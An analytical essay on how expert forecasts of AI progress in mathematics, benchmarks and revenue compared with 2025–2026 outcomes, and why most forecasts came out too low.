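Well-known people have often predicted faster AI progress than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had collected five settled predictions by September, and four had failed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site looks for the most attention-grabbing claims, which are more likely to be wrong. Todd thinks AI company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

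### Levels and events in mathematics

Mathematics offers the clearest comparison between level and event-date questions, because panels answered both kinds shortly before AI became much better at mathematics. Todd reports that in ESPAI's December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians could take several years to formally validate the result. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

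LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of 277 experts, asked a similar question between August 18 and September 15, 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve it, by 2040. Bazir gives the corresponding figure for 2030 as 20%. A straight line between the two figures reaches 50% in about 2038.

LEAP's median forecast was that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath at the end of 2030, which also makes the end of 2030 the median date for reaching 75%. AI had passed that score by September 2026.

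| Question | Median date | Reached by | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP: 75% on FrontierMath | end of 2030 | September 2026 | at least 4 |
| LEAP: help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | about 2038 | September 2026, if the solution holds | about 11 |
| ESPAI: solve a famous open problem | about 2054 | September 2026, if the solution holds | about 28 |

The level forecast was the least wrong. The XPT shows the same pattern, with experts giving the benchmark outcomes a 21–44% chance but the olympiad gold only 9%. The question's format may not be the reason, though. Todd, who gave a Millennium Prize solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027, says he expected a wider gap between solving problems with known answers, like FrontierMath's, and having a new insight. He and others may have been wrong about that gap, and no change in wording could have fixed that error. LEAP's event question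 also set a lower bar than ESPAI's and came a month after AI's olympiad gold, so it isn't surprising that its respondents predicted an earlier date.

These event questions are also a selected sample. People talk about them because the events came early, and nobody compiles a list of the proofs that experts expected AI to find by 2026 but that it hasn't found.

Level questions had the clear advantage of revealing forecasting errors earlier. FrontierMath scores were already visibly ahead of LEAP's median forecast by the end of 2025, while the error in the event question's forecast did not show until the event happened.

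It can also be hard to judge whether a predicted event has happened. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she had decided that her prediction was wrong, but Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* explains that the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed.

### Why so many forecasts were too low

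Part of the pattern comes from when forecasts get scored. An indicator that passes its 2030 median in 2026 shows right away that the forecast was too low, but a slow-moving indicator can't show that a forecast was too high until 2030. Suppose a panel makes 20 unbiased forecasts for 2030, of which ten will turn out too low and ten too high. If three indicators pass their medians by 2026, those three forecasts will be the only ones scored so far, and all of them will have been too low.

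Counting only forecasts whose date has arrived removes the bias from early scoring, and with it LEAP's most striking misses, including the 94% on FrontierMath. AI Digest's seven medians and LEAP's two for the end of 2025 remain. Seven of those nine were too low, though two of the seven were nearly exact. If outcomes were equally likely to fall above or below the median, at least seven of nine would fall above it about 9% of the time. Adding the XPT's three benchmarks makes it ten of twelve, and at least that many would fall above the median about 2% of the time. The evidence is weaker than these percentages imply, because the questions overlap and FrontierMath appears twice. Early scoring exaggerates the tendency to forecast too low, but probably doesn't create all of it.

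Growth bias, the failure to compound, explains less of the forecast errors than one might expect. LEAP's median expert correctly compounded the long-run trend, in which task length doubles every seven months. Todd's forecast of six hours implies doubling about every four months, the recent trend, so the two differed because they assumed different growth rates. AI Digest's respondents also reasoned in multiples when they forecast revenue, but their multiples were too small. Todd's misreading of early gains on the S-curve did affect his benchmark forecasts, but he had corrected it by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

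The better-supported explanation is that forecasters expected progress to slow down or return to an older trend. Todd's early forecasts, for example, were often halfway between the old pace and the newer one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a researcher who had expected progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025, but later expected it to be much faster. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that two of them shortened their estimates of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, which raises the expected growth over a year from 4.5-fold to between six- and eightfold.

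Progress may also have sped up in a way that nobody could have been expected to foresee. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, which fits the FrontierMath record, where the forecasting error was modest at the end of 2025 and very large nine months later. But that speed-up can't explain the XPT's misses, which the Forecasting Research Institute had already scored by then, and it came too late to explain much of the revenue growth in 2025.

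When a 2026 outcome is above the forecast, the data can't distinguish between experts expecting a slowdown that didn't happen and experts failing to expect an acceleration. An analyst would need to know the growth rate each expert expected in each year, which LEAP didn't ask for. It could help to group the experts by whether their written reasons predicted a slowdown, then compare the two groups' forecast errors.

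Intervals that are too narrow make outcomes fall outside the range too often, but on both sides, so they can't explain medians that are mostly too low. It is still unknown whether LEAP's intervals are too narrow. Todd's three out of five is about what well-judged 50% intervals would produce, but it comes from one person's forecasts on five related questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has the 25% and 75% quantiles of more than 300 experts for the end of 2025, and could now publish how often outcomes fell between them.
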